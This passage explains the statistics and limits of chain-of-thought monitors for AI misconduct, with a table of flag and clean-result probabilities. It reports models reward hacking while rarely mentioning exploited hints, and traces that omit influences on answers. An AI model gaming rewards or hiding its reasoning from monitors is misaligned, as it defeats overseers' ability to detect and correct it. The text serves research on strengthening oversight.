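A flagged trace and a clean one are not equally informative. Suppose that 10% of runs involve misconduct and that a monitor wrongly flags 5% of the innocent runs:

| Share of misconduct the monitor catches | Chance of misconduct after a flag | Chance of misconduct after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 1.2% |
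| 30% | 40% | 7.6% |

Even the weak monitor's flags are useful because they raise the chance of misconduct from 10% to 40%, but its clean results lower it only to 7.6%. The main concern with a flag is how rare misconduct is. If misconduct occurs in one run in 10,000, fewer than one flag in 500 is correct even for the better monitor, so someone has to investigate each flag before acting on it.

When a monitor finds no misconduct, the strength of that evidence depends on how much misconduct the monitor catches, and developers can't assume that this share is high. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, models in most of the training environments almost never mentioned the hints they exploited. Bürger and colleagues found that a trace can leave out an important influence even when the model needs the trace to reach its answer. Much of a trace may also have no effect on the answer, so a long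 and careful argument is not evidence that the model used it to reach its answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) recommends examining each link between a model's computation, its trace and the monitor. For agents, it adds the links from reasoning to action and from action to monitoring. If a monitor catches nearly every admission of cheating in a set of test traces, the developer still does not know how often the model cheats without admitting it. To find out, the developer needs cases where other evidence shows that the model cheated, such as planted opportunities to cheat or a record of the model's actions.
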